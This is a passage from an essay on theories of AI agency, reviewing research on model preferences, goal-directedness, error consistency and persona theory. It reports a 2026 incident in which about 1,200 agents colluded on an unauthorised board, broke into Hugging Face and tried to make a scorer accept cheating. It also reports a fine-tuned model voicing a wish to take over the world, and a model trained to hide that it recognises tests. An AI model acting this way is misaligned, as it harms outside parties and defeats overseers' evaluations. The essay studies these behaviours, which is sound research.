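In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether such preferences stay the same when the question format changes. They put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, including GPT-4o. In some versions they reversed the order of the answer options, and in others they asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

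They also had models judge job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating greatly changed their preference between letters with long-term and short-term outlooks, but made almost no difference to their preferences about hierarchy.

Finally, Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in the same 11 countries that Mazeika and colleagues had used, once on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way and once on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. On the four-point scale, it ranked some countries above others. On the five-point scale, it chose "no preference" every time. They concluded that such answers are largely products of the question format, and that we should not read them as deep biases in the model.

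### How both results can hold

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's answers are coherent within one format, while Khan and colleagues found that answers change between formats. Both findings can be true of the same model, because it could have a coherent ranking in each format that differs from its rankings in the others.

Mazeika and colleagues tested some format changes on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the request, relabelled the options, and put the questions after long software logs. The utilities from different versions of the questions correlated strongly, but every version required the model to pick one of two options.

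A high correlation between formats over 500 very different events is also weak evidence that the order of near-ties is stable. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and each format shifts every utility at random by about 0.2. The correlation between two formats will be 0.96, because the shifts are small compared with large gaps such as the one between asteroids and kayaks. But if a life in one country has a utility 0.1 higher than a life in another, any given format has about a 36% chance of reversing their order.

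GPT-4o's ranking of countries may therefore only reflect how it breaks ties, just as a shopper who thinks two mugs are equally good may still take the blue one whenever she has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues found a related habit in their own data. Models with no clear preference often picked the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever option it stood for. Averaging over both orders of the options turns these choices into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then predicted held-out choices better. However, averaging doesn't remove a weak tendency to pick a particular country.

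Alternatively, GPT-4o may have learned from training that "no preference" is the acceptable answer about human lives, and may give that answer even though its other choices would follow the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model may deny preferring one country's people over another's when asked directly.

An experiment could separate these explanations by offering a choice between unequal numbers of lives, along with a neutral option. If one Japanese life counts as much as ten American lives to GPT-4o, it should save one person in Japan rather than five in the United States. If the ranking only breaks ties, it should save the five. If it chooses "no preference", it has probably learned to avoid ranking lives, and researchers would have to observe what it does in a task that doesn't ask for its preferences, such as sending out ambulances in a simulated emergency.

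Both studies used models released by early 2025. Developers have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so researchers can now test the claimed trend. If coherence rises with capability, the models of 2026 should fit a utility function better than GPT-4o did. If that rise reflects increasingly stable values, their rankings should also change less when a neutral option appears.

### Do models use their full abilities?

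A system can state a preference and do little about it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured how far models use the abilities they have towards a goal that somebody gives them. Their formula is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}},$$

where $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means full use. The mouse-and-cheese measure gives a clumsy mouse a low score even if it is doing its best, whereas this one is meant to separate lack of ability from lack of effort.

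The models worked in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about 10%. A single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by 0.9 cm, while the average of nine readings is typically off by only 0.3 cm.

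To estimate $R_{\text{able}}$, Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the task separately. They measured how accurately it estimated a block's height when that was all it had to do, then simulated towers built with errors of that size. Suppose that, with four blocks, towers of two random blocks average 15 cm and towers of the tallest two average 17 cm. If a model's simulated towers average 16.8 cm but its actual towers average 16.2 cm, its score is $(16.2 - 15)/(16.8 - 15)$, or 0.67.

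Most of the eight models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their capabilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

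The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to describe something fairly stable about each model. The ranking also roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they remained well below what its measured abilities allowed.

An agent that cared only about the tower would have used its full abilities. A defender of expected utility theory can reply that the models also had a goal of being brief, since developers may have trained them to keep their answers short. Everitt and colleagues accept this possibility and claim to measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions. The explanation would gain support if models trained without pressure to be brief used their abilities more fully.

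The measure also assumes that models try hard on the separate parts. A model that was careless on these as well would appear less able than it is, so its score would be too high. Everitt and colleagues could not test reasoning models systematically because these often invented the simulated world's replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The agent in that study kept to its goal when the researchers transformed the task without making it harder, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

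### Consistent and inconsistent errors

An average score doesn't show whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that this matters for safety, because a system that pursues the wrong goal should fail consistently. A system that is merely a "hot mess" should fail unpredictably. They divide error into two parts and measure the share that is inconsistent:

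$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},$$

$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i\text{variance}_i}{\sum_i\text{error}_i}.$$

The sums run over all questions in a test. Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. An error-incoherence of 0 means all errors are consistent, and 1 means none are.

Suppose two models write a program many times, and each fails 20% of the checks on average. One always fails the same fifth of the checks, so its results never vary and its error-incoherence is 0. The other fails every check in a random fifth of its attempts. Its squared bias on each check is $0.2^2=0.04$ and its variance is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$, so its error-incoherence is 0.8.

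Hägele and colleagues put questions about science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. Errors were less consistent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared answers to the same question. In science and programming, the longer half of a model's attempts at a question had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

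Giving a model a larger reasoning budget had the opposite effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This may be because a larger budget lets a model go back and correct mistakes, whereas an unusually long attempt under a fixed budget may be long because it has gone wrong. Averaging several answers helped more, with variance falling in proportion to the number averaged. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

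Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although this second trend was noisy.

Mazeika and colleagues use "coherence" differently from Hägele and colleagues, so their finding that coherence rises doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. Suppose a model picks tea over coffee 60% of the time, coffee over water 60% of the time, and tea over water 69% of the time. Its average preferences are orderly, though its individual choices vary a lot. A utility model with random noise can fit these choices well, including their variation, while Hägele and colleagues count the variation as incoherence if there is a correct answer.

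Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced systems fail on hard tasks, the failures will mostly resemble industrial accidents and will less often come from consistently pursuing a wrong goal. I think this goes further than their measure allows, because the consistency of a system's errors can differ from the consistency of its goals. For example, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has no unwanted goal. A thief who tries a different window each night does have a consistent goal, but an observer who records only the windows will see only variance. Whether behavior looks consistent depends on which outcomes the researchers compare, as in Dennett's example of a stockbroker who could order the same shares with many different movements.

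They also make an exception for cases where developers reward something other than what they want. A more capable model should then get better at pursuing the wrong objective, and consistent error could come to dominate. They believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind.

### One agent or many characters?

The studies above mostly treat a language model as one agent with one set of preferences. A rival theory, the "simulators" view, named after a 2022 essay by the writer Janus, treats it as a predictor that enacts characters. Before developers turn a model into an assistant, they train it to continue text, and continuing a story well requires working out what each character wants and believes. On this view, goals belong to the characters and need not belong to the network that produces them.

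Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) at Anthropic develop this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They think we can predict an AI assistant's behavior largely from the Assistant's traits, much as we would predict a person's behavior from theirs. They don't claim that the general idea is original. The forum post *LLMs roleplay characters* recommends Janus's essay as background to the idea.

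One result from Mazeika and colleagues fits this theory well. They told a single model to answer as various American politicians and fitted a utility function to each. The correlation between the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, while the correlation between those for Sanders and Donald Trump was only 0.13. Because the network was the same in every case, it makes more sense to assign each utility function to a character than to the network.

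The two theories make different predictions about what happens when developers train a model to put security flaws in code for users who asked for ordinary help. If training strengthens rewarded behaviour in a single agent, we should expect more flawed code, and perhaps carelessness in similar work. The persona theory's prediction depends on what sort of character would do this to a user. A malicious one might, so the theory predicts that the model will also become malicious in conversations unrelated to code.

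Researchers have run this experiment, and the trained model expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Other researchers then kept the code in the training examples the same but changed the prompts so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code. This time the model did not become broadly malicious. The persona theory predicts this result, because writing flawed code on request is compatible with being helpful.

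A defender of the single-agent theory can plausibly say that the second model simply learned to follow instructions, but that doesn't explain why the first model's bad behaviour spread so far. GPT-4o's internal activity also favours the persona theory. Researchers found a pattern of activity that became stronger after such training and that also appeared when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern increased the bad behaviour, and weakening it reduced the behaviour.

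However, Marks and colleagues published their account after these results, which they describe as surprising. The theory implies that the Assistant draws on descriptions of AI systems in the training text, so a better test is whether those descriptions affect the finished assistant. In a 2026 experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, more descriptions of malign AI made the assistant behave worse, and more descriptions of benign AI made it behave better.

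Some model behaviour doesn't look like any character's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues compare this to an actor who has received inconsistent directions. They could say the same about another finding by Khan and colleagues, who told models to answer surveys as people from particular countries would. With one set of prompts, the models' answers differed from human answers about six times as much, on average, as the answers of people from different countries differed from one another.

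Bad acting is a reasonable explanation of each failure, but it could be used to explain away almost anything. To pass Lakatos's test, it must predict something new, for example that these errors will become rarer as models get better at portraying characters.

Marks and colleagues are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for all of an AI assistant's goals. The network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant only to serve them, or it might work like a simulation program that has no aims. If the Assistant accounts for all of the system's goals, developers could make the system safe by giving that character good intentions, but if the network has its own aims, developers can learn much less about the system from the Assistant's good behavior.

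### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that nobody had authorised. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

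The investigators concluded that the agents' efforts centred on the scorer, the program that decided whether an agent had passed the test. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, reports that in their reconstruction, the motive for the attack was to find out how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that agents spent several days trying to get the scorer to accept cheating. The evidence about motive is weaker because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

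The theory that an agent trained on reward will pursue the reward signal itself came closest to predicting this. An AIXI agent, for example, would have a strong incentive to interfere with whatever produces its reward. But the theory did not predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate, or that they would attack an outside company. It also fails for CoinRun, where the agent passed up the coin that had earned its reward and kept going right. Anyone who uses the theory to explain the attack would need to explain why training led one system to pursue the reward signal but not the other.

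The incident alone can't refute the forecast that Hägele and colleagues had published six months earlier, because the forecast is about what most failures will be like. It does seem to conflict with the forecast, since about 700 agents took part in the attack, and days of coordinated effort look more like the consistent pursuit of an unwanted goal than an accident. But their exception may apply if OpenAI's training had rewarded high scores however the agents obtained them. We can't tell whether the incident counts against the forecast without knowing what the training rewarded.

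The persona theory can explain the attack too, by supposing that training produced a character who cheats. So can instrumental convergence, because access to other computers is useful for many goals. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators admits that she had not expected the attack. These explanations are easy to give now, but they predict different results in tests that researchers could still run.

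| Explanation | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The agents pursue the score itself | They should lose interest in cheating when nothing scores their work |
| Training produced a character who cheats | They should also be dishonest in ordinary conversations unrelated to tests |
| The agents seek access as a means to other goals | They should keep seeking it after they have beaten the scorer |
| Training rewarded the wrong thing, and errors are otherwise inconsistent | Agents trained with a better reward should mostly fail in different ways each time |

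Training records would help to choose between these explanations. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address its causes. If investigators found such a run, supporters of each theory could write down how they expected a copy of the model retrained without it to behave, and developers could then retrain the copy.

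## How can the concepts in a theory of agency be judged?

To predict what an agent will do, we first have to decide what counts as an agent. METR's investigators counted about 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident, but we could also treat the whole group as one agent that used the message board as its memory. Both descriptions fit every message the investigators read, but they suggest different remedies. Closing the message board might have disabled a single group agent, whereas most of 1,200 separate agents would probably have kept looking for a way to pass the test.

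Past predictions often can't settle which concepts a theory should use. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show why. An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have equally good records. But they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. We trust "green" because we think it is the better concept, though the emeralds examined so far give us no reason to prefer it. A theory that forecasts an agent's behaviour in new situations has the same problem, since its users must assume which features of the old situations will carry over.

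### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher and logician Rudolf Carnap proposed criteria for choosing between concepts. In a 1950 account quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described explication as replacing a "more or less inexact concept" with an exact one. Brun (2015) calls this re-engineering a concept for theoretical purposes. A definition of "agent" therefore doesn't have to capture what people have always meant by the word, as long as it serves the old concept's purposes better.

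One of Carnap's examples was "fish". People used to call whales fish, and zoologists replaced this concept with one that excludes them. The new concept is similar to the old one, since it still covers cod, sharks and most other animals that people called fish. It is more exact, because zoologists have rules for applying it. It is also more fruitful, which for Carnap meant that scientists can use it to state more general laws. For example, we can expect a newly discovered fish in the zoologists' sense to have gills, whereas a fish in the old sense might have only lungs. Carnap's last criterion, simplicity, matters only once a concept has met the other three.

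The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that similarity ensures the new concept still addresses the original subject, while the other criteria justify the replacement. These aims can conflict, because a definition may become more fruitful by moving away from ordinary use.

Carnap's standard includes fruitfulness, which overlaps with the rival standard of predictive power. But a concept can also be fruitful because it lets us prove a theorem or find a mistake, and we can often see this before it has led to any predictions.

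### Applying the criteria to the causal definition

Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

They make this exact by turning it into an experimental procedure. Suppose a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left the rest of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

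$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. An experimenter now puts the cheese on the left 90% of the time and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse switches to going left, it has adapted to a change in what its actions bring about.

She can also find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. She makes the cheese arrive equally often wherever the mouse ends up, then changes how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The measure of goal-directedness by MacDermott and colleagues can't make this distinction between ends and means, because it uses only the mouse's actual policy.

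Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under certain assumptions. One is that agents make the best decision after every change, and another is that no two agents share a goal. When a human and a robot want exactly the same thing, the procedure counts them as one agent, and it might do the same with 1,200 copies of a model that all pursued the same score.

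The procedure can also miss an agent. Suppose a regular customer tips a waiter after every meal, using her employer's money. The tip comes too late to improve that meal, but she eats well because the waiter knows her policy. In cases like this, the procedure treats the tip as something that merely happens, because the tip itself affects nothing she wants.

The definition has been fruitful. For example, it exposed a mistake in an earlier safety analysis. In 2021, a team led by Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, proposed rewarding a recommendation system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. They argued that the system would then have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that if engineers fitted the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the model's predictions,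 and therefore the recommendations. By the causal definition, the system would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The original argument works only if the engineers obtain the user model by some other method.

The definition also helps with the question CoinRun raised about the actor, which chooses moves, and the critic, which estimates future reward. In a simplified actor-critic system, the procedure finds two agents. The critic aims at accurate estimates, and the actor aims at whatever the critic rates highly. If the variables that separate them are left out, the procedure finds a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Both descriptions are accurate, but someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that nothing in the system was trying to influence the reward.

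Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, also use the definition to define "functional agency", which requires a system to act towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They treat all three as matters of degree. For instance, a robotic gripper that adjusts its grip after a failure adapts more deeply than a language model that responds to the conversation without changing its parameters.

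Applying this one-sentence definition is laborious. To find out whether one variable affects another, the experimenter changes the first while holding the remaining variables fixed, and repeats this for every combination of their values. With ten two-valued variables, testing every ordered pair may take $90\times2^8=23{,}040$ comparisons. Kenton and colleagues point to faster methods, but these require further assumptions.

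### The thermostat and its designer

The definition is similar enough to the ordinary concept to include people, who usually change their behaviour when told that their actions now have different effects. Thermostats are harder to classify. Suppose a thermostat switches on a heater whenever the room is below 20°C, and somebody replaces the heater with a cooler. On a cold day, the thermostat switches the cooler on and leaves it on while the room gets colder. It doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have made a thermostat that switched it on above 20°C. The thermostat and its design process do adapt when taken together, so the combined system is an agent.

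This is informative, though it may look like an evasion. The thermostat pursued a sensible goal only because its designers had matched it to a heater, and they are not there to match it to the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

A frozen network that plays a video game is like the thermostat. A frozen language model may be different. If its instructions state that the "delete" command now archives files and the "archive" command deletes them, it can swap the two commands without retraining. It would then pass the test for this change, but it might fail if it had to discover a change by itself. An evaluator could measure both abilities and would learn more from the results than from a yes-or-no answer about whether the model is an agent.

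### Is agency relative to a frame?

Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on where we draw its boundary. Abel and colleagues argue that each of the four properties they require of an agent depends on a similar choice.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave an example for the boundary. A stick can count as part of the person using it or as part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, falling is something the wall does, and we have to choose causal variables to deny that the wall is the source of this action. Someone could claim that a broken thermostat that always gives the same output has the goal of giving that output. Adaptation depends on what counts as a change. A policy that takes a different action in each situation seems to adapt, but it is also a fixed table that never changes. Since agency combines these properties, Abel and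 colleagues conclude that it depends on the same choices.

Their premises are plausible, but they show only that reasonable frames can disagree about many systems, or nearly all. Some systems may still get the same verdict in every frame that anyone would seriously propose, and a person planning a holiday is probably one of them.

Abel and colleagues' claim that the choices are arbitrary is also doubtful, because the question being asked determines the frame. A tenant who wants to know whether her room will stay warm after somebody replaces the heater should draw the boundary around the thermostat alone, because the designers won't come back to rebuild it. A manufacturer that wants to know whether its next thermostat will suit new heaters should include the designers.

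Speed in physics also depends on the reference frame, but it isn't a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Everyone who uses the same frame gets the same answer, and a simple rule converts one answer into the other, whereas Abel and colleagues have no rule for converting judgments of agency between frames.

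Their argument therefore defeats definitions that leave out the frame, but an objective definition can include it. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted that their results depend on the variables in the model. For example, if the experimenter records the mouse's position but not the cheese, her procedure will identify being on the right as the mouse's goal. That result is correct for those variables but wrong about the mouse, and she can fix it by adding the cheese to the model.

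In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency arises from social interactions rather than being a property of an individual, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal context. They warn that companies have an incentive to call their models agents because this can shift blame from the company to the model. The warning is reasonable, but a court can hold a company responsible for a system whether or not the system adapts when the effects of its actions change.

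### Active inference

Friston and some of his colleagues have tried to extend active inference from the brain to all living things. In their theory, a system has a model $p$ of how hidden causes $s$ produce its observations $o$, and a belief $q$ about those causes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes perception and action as two routes to the same objective, which is to minimise the free energy

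$$F=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s)\,\|\,p(s\mid o)\big)-\ln p(o).$$

The first term measures how far the belief is from what the model implies, given the observation. The second measures how surprising the observation was.

Suppose a woman's model gives only a 1% probability to feeling cold, and she feels cold. The surprise is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.61 nats. Given the cold, her model implies an 80% chance that the window is open and a 20% chance that the heater has broken. At first she thinks these equally likely, which adds 0.22 nats to the surprise and makes her free energy 4.83. When she revises her beliefs to 80% and 20%, free energy falls to 4.61. She then closes the window and feels warm, which her model gave a 99% probability, and free energy falls to 0.01.

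She could also have reduced her surprise by learning to expect the cold. Jan Kulveit, a researcher who has applied active inference to AI, tells Daniel Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that theorists deal with this problem through "fixed priors", expectations that experience doesn't change. For example, evolution may have fixed an expected body temperature, and people then learn further expectations, such as that they will be wearing a jacket when they go out in winter.

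Critics object that nothing could refute such a theory. If the woman closes the window, a theorist can say she expected to be warm, and if she takes a cold bath, that she expected that instead. More generally, a theorist can turn any utility function $U$ into an expectation by making $p(o)$ proportional to $e^{U(o)}$. The surprise is then $-U(o)$ plus a constant, so minimising surprise is the same as maximising utility. Unless something limits the expectations, active inference can fit any behaviour for the same reason that unrestricted utility functions can.

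Defenders reply that the free energy principle was never meant to be a testable hypothesis. They compare it to the principle of least action, from which physicists derive equations of motion. A physicist can't use that principle to predict how a pendulum will move until she specifies the pendulum's energy. She can then test the resulting equation with a stopwatch. Similarly, a researcher can use the free energy principle to build a model of a rat in a maze, specify what the modeled rat expects, and compare the model's behavior with the real rat's.

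This answers the objection to the principle, but if the model predicts the rat's behaviour, its success is mostly due to the particular expectations the researcher put in. The principle deserves some credit if a reinforcement learning model with as many adjustable parts predicts it less well. Physicists trust the principle of least action partly because short formulas for energy have worked for a huge range of systems. Researchers would have similar reason to trust active inference if the expectations they fitted to one task kept predicting behaviour in others.

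Some claims within active inference are easier to test. According to Kulveit, neuroscientists mostly accept that the brain predicts what it will sense, but they disagree about whether the same machinery also controls action. Filan doubts that belief and desire are similar enough for this, because we revise our beliefs to fit the world but act to make the world fit our desires. Looking at a picture of a cup should satisfy an expectation of seeing a cup, yet people reach for the cup. Kulveit answers that the brain works backwards from an expected future to the muscle positions that would probably lead to it. A theorist could also rule out the picture by adding the cup's weight and warmth to the expectation, but she would have to add them before seeing what the person does.

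Kulveit compares the theory to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were still unsure which formulations were equivalent. He doesn't think the theory's untidiness shows that it is wrong, but he wonders whether trying to explain everything with free energy is too ambitious.

In December 2023, he and his colleagues published a paper that describes language models as atypical active inference agents. A model learning to predict text resembles a brain predicting its sensory input, except that the model's outputs don't affect the text it receives next. After release, its answers do affect the world, for instance when people post them online, but those effects return to the model slowly or not at all. The paper identifies this missing feedback as the main difference from living agents and considers what might happen as feedback gets faster. Coding agents now see the result of each command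 within seconds, although they usually don't learn from it permanently. The theory was useful because it led researchers to a specific difference they could observe, whether or not the theory is true of all living things.

### Is agency a natural kind?

A more general criticism is that no single theory could capture agency, because agency isn't one thing. Some critics argued in 2026 that it is not a natural kind, meaning a category that exists in the world independently of our interests. Human behaviour comes from a mix of impulses, habits and emotions, while a language model's behaviour comes from tendencies it learned by predicting text, combined with the characters it portrays. On this view, "agency" is a useful summary of many processes, and it may mislead us when we extend it from people to AI.

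The critics compare this to Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. Parfit held that whether someone is the same person as before is really a question about other facts, such as how her present memories and intentions connect with earlier ones. Likewise, once we know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there may be nothing further to discover about whether it is an agent. The critics worry that people who treat agency as a natural kind tend to assume that it has an ideal form, usually utility maximisation, and that existing agents are imperfect versions of it. Developers who train systems on this assumption might help make it true.

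One reply is that this standard would exclude too much. W. V. O. Quine's view suggests that a category is legitimate if it is useful in our best scientific theories, a test that treats agency like many concepts in biology. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) explains how a category can be real without a sharp boundary. Its members share properties that tend to occur together because of causal mechanisms. For example, members of a species resemble one another because they interbreed and share ancestors, even though hybrids blur the boundaries between species.

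The critics accepted that "natural kind" may itself have no sharp boundary, and said their main concern was the assumption of an ideal. This narrows the disagreement, since someone can use the causal definition without believing that all agents are developing into utility maximisers.

Whether any mechanism makes the properties of agents occur together in AI remains an empirical question. Animals that pursue goals usually also remember, explore and protect themselves, because evolution favoured the combination. A chess program can plan many moves ahead without doing any of those things. If developers keep training systems on long tasks, which reward memory, planning and recovery from mistakes together, the properties may begin to coincide in AI too. Researchers could check this by measuring each property separately in many systems and testing how strongly they correlate.

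### Different models for different sciences

Hallgren argues that each science uses the model of an agent that predicts best for its own purposes, and he doesn't look for a single concept of agency. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism with no brain that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. If researchers cut that path, it soon finds the second best.

A control theorist can model the mould as a network of tubes in which the density $\rho_i$ of each tube moves towards a target $\rho_i^*$ and towards the density of its neighbours:

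$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt}=\alpha(\rho_i^*-\rho_i)+\beta\sum_{j}(\rho_j-\rho_i).$$

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two effects. This model has no memory beyond the current densities, so it predicts that the mould won't get better with practice. A developmental biologist treats regions of the mould as small agents that pursue local goals, and expects the mould to cope with disturbances it has never met. Computer scientists treat the mould as a search algorithm and predict how much longer it will take in a larger maze. Many cognitive scientists would not call it an agent because it has no mental picture of its goal.

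Hallgren reports that different predictions succeed in different settings, and concludes that none of these models is simply wrong. This is convincing when the models answer different questions. But if one model implies that the mould will solve the same maze faster the second time and another implies that it won't, they can't both be right about that experiment. Pluralism about agents therefore works best when researchers in each science state where their model applies. The models' false assumptions would then be what Musgrave called domain assumptions.

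### Dimensions and thresholds

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, keeps one concept of agency but gives it five dimensions. The basic dimension is goal-directedness, whose minimal form he understands much as Dennett does. The others are autonomy (acting without someone else's prompting), efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, and intentionality, which requires acting for reasons. One system is more of an agent than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. A bacterium affects the physical world directly but can't plan, while a network that plays a video game can plan but affects only a virtual world, so neither is more of an agent than the other.

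Dung defends his account by listing six virtues, several of which resemble Carnap's criteria. He wants an account to be faithful to established usage, determinate enough to apply, informative, and neutral on whether agents must have evolved or be made of living tissue. Simplicity isn't on his list, and his five dimensions are harder to use than one, but they are informative. Dung wrote that a language model on its own lacks autonomy and efficacy, because it runs only when prompted and produces only text. Developers have since connected such models to tools and to software that keeps them running. We can use Dung's account to describe what this changed without deciding when the models became agents.

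van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, think we still need a threshold, because calling something an agent changes how we treat it. We rely on machines, but we trust agents, and we may leave them unsupervised. On their account, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its environment, on the ways it can respond, and on what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They concluded in 2024 that language models weren't agents yet. Their practical point is a good one, but people who make different decisions may need different thresholds. A hospital might need to know whether a system can start a treatment that nobody requested, which is a threshold on autonomy alone.

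### Agency and life

Some theorists connect agency closely with life. Dung holds that every living thing is at least minimally goal-directed. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) reports that Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that current language models are not agents. It also cites the philosopher Christian List, who thinks agency can exist in biological, social and electronic systems. Companies seem to be evidence for List's view, since a company can pursue goals for a century without being alive.

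The concept of life has similar problems to the concept of agency. Viruses evolve but can't reproduce without a host cell, and mules are alive but almost never reproduce. Biologists manage without an agreed definition because they don't need one to study how a cell divides or how a mule digests its food. The organisms they know also share a common ancestry, so a new species that has some of the usual properties of life will probably have the others.

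A definition of life becomes more important when scientists look for life on other planets, because they have to choose instruments before they know what they will find. Developers face a similar problem when they choose tests for a new kind of AI system. Its properties may not come in the combinations familiar from animals, and if developers' concept of an agent is too narrow, they may not test for the properties that turn out to matter.

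## How do machine learning systems differ from other objects of theory?

Biologists can work without a definition of life partly because their organisms change slowly. A fruit fly caught this year is much like one caught in 1950, and theories about fruit flies don't affect how it behaves. Developers, by contrast, replace AI systems within months and train many of them on text that includes theories about AI. These systems are also easier to experiment on than almost anything else scientists study. Some of these differences justify demanding more from a theory's predictions, and others make its concepts harder to choose.

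### Readable weights

A neural network's weights are numbers in a file, and anyone who has the file can read all of them and record every intermediate result as the network runs. Neuroscientists can't do this for a human brain. They have come closest with *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons. Biologists published a map of the worm's connections in 1986, but they still can't work out most of its behaviour from the map, which doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another.

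A network's file includes these strengths, so in one sense Altair is right that we already know the laws behind AI. But the file doesn't label which numbers amount to a belief or a goal. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether researchers can detect one belief, that a conversation is a test. So that they could check the results, they trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign in its answer whenever it took a conversation for a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for interpreting the network's activity, using only what came before the sign. None of the methods reliably predicted which answers would contain it.

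The sign is an imperfect indicator of the belief. It appeared in nearly every answer to a well-known multiple-choice exam, but also in about 15% of answers to ordinary users' messages. Even so, Donnelly and colleagues consider this an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous cues.

Readable weights therefore make it more urgent to define concepts such as "goal". A theorist who claims that a network has a goal can't say that the goal is unobservable, so she should specify which patterns in the weights would count as one. Outsiders often can't check her answer, because the developers of the leading proprietary models don't release the weights.

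### Copies and reruns

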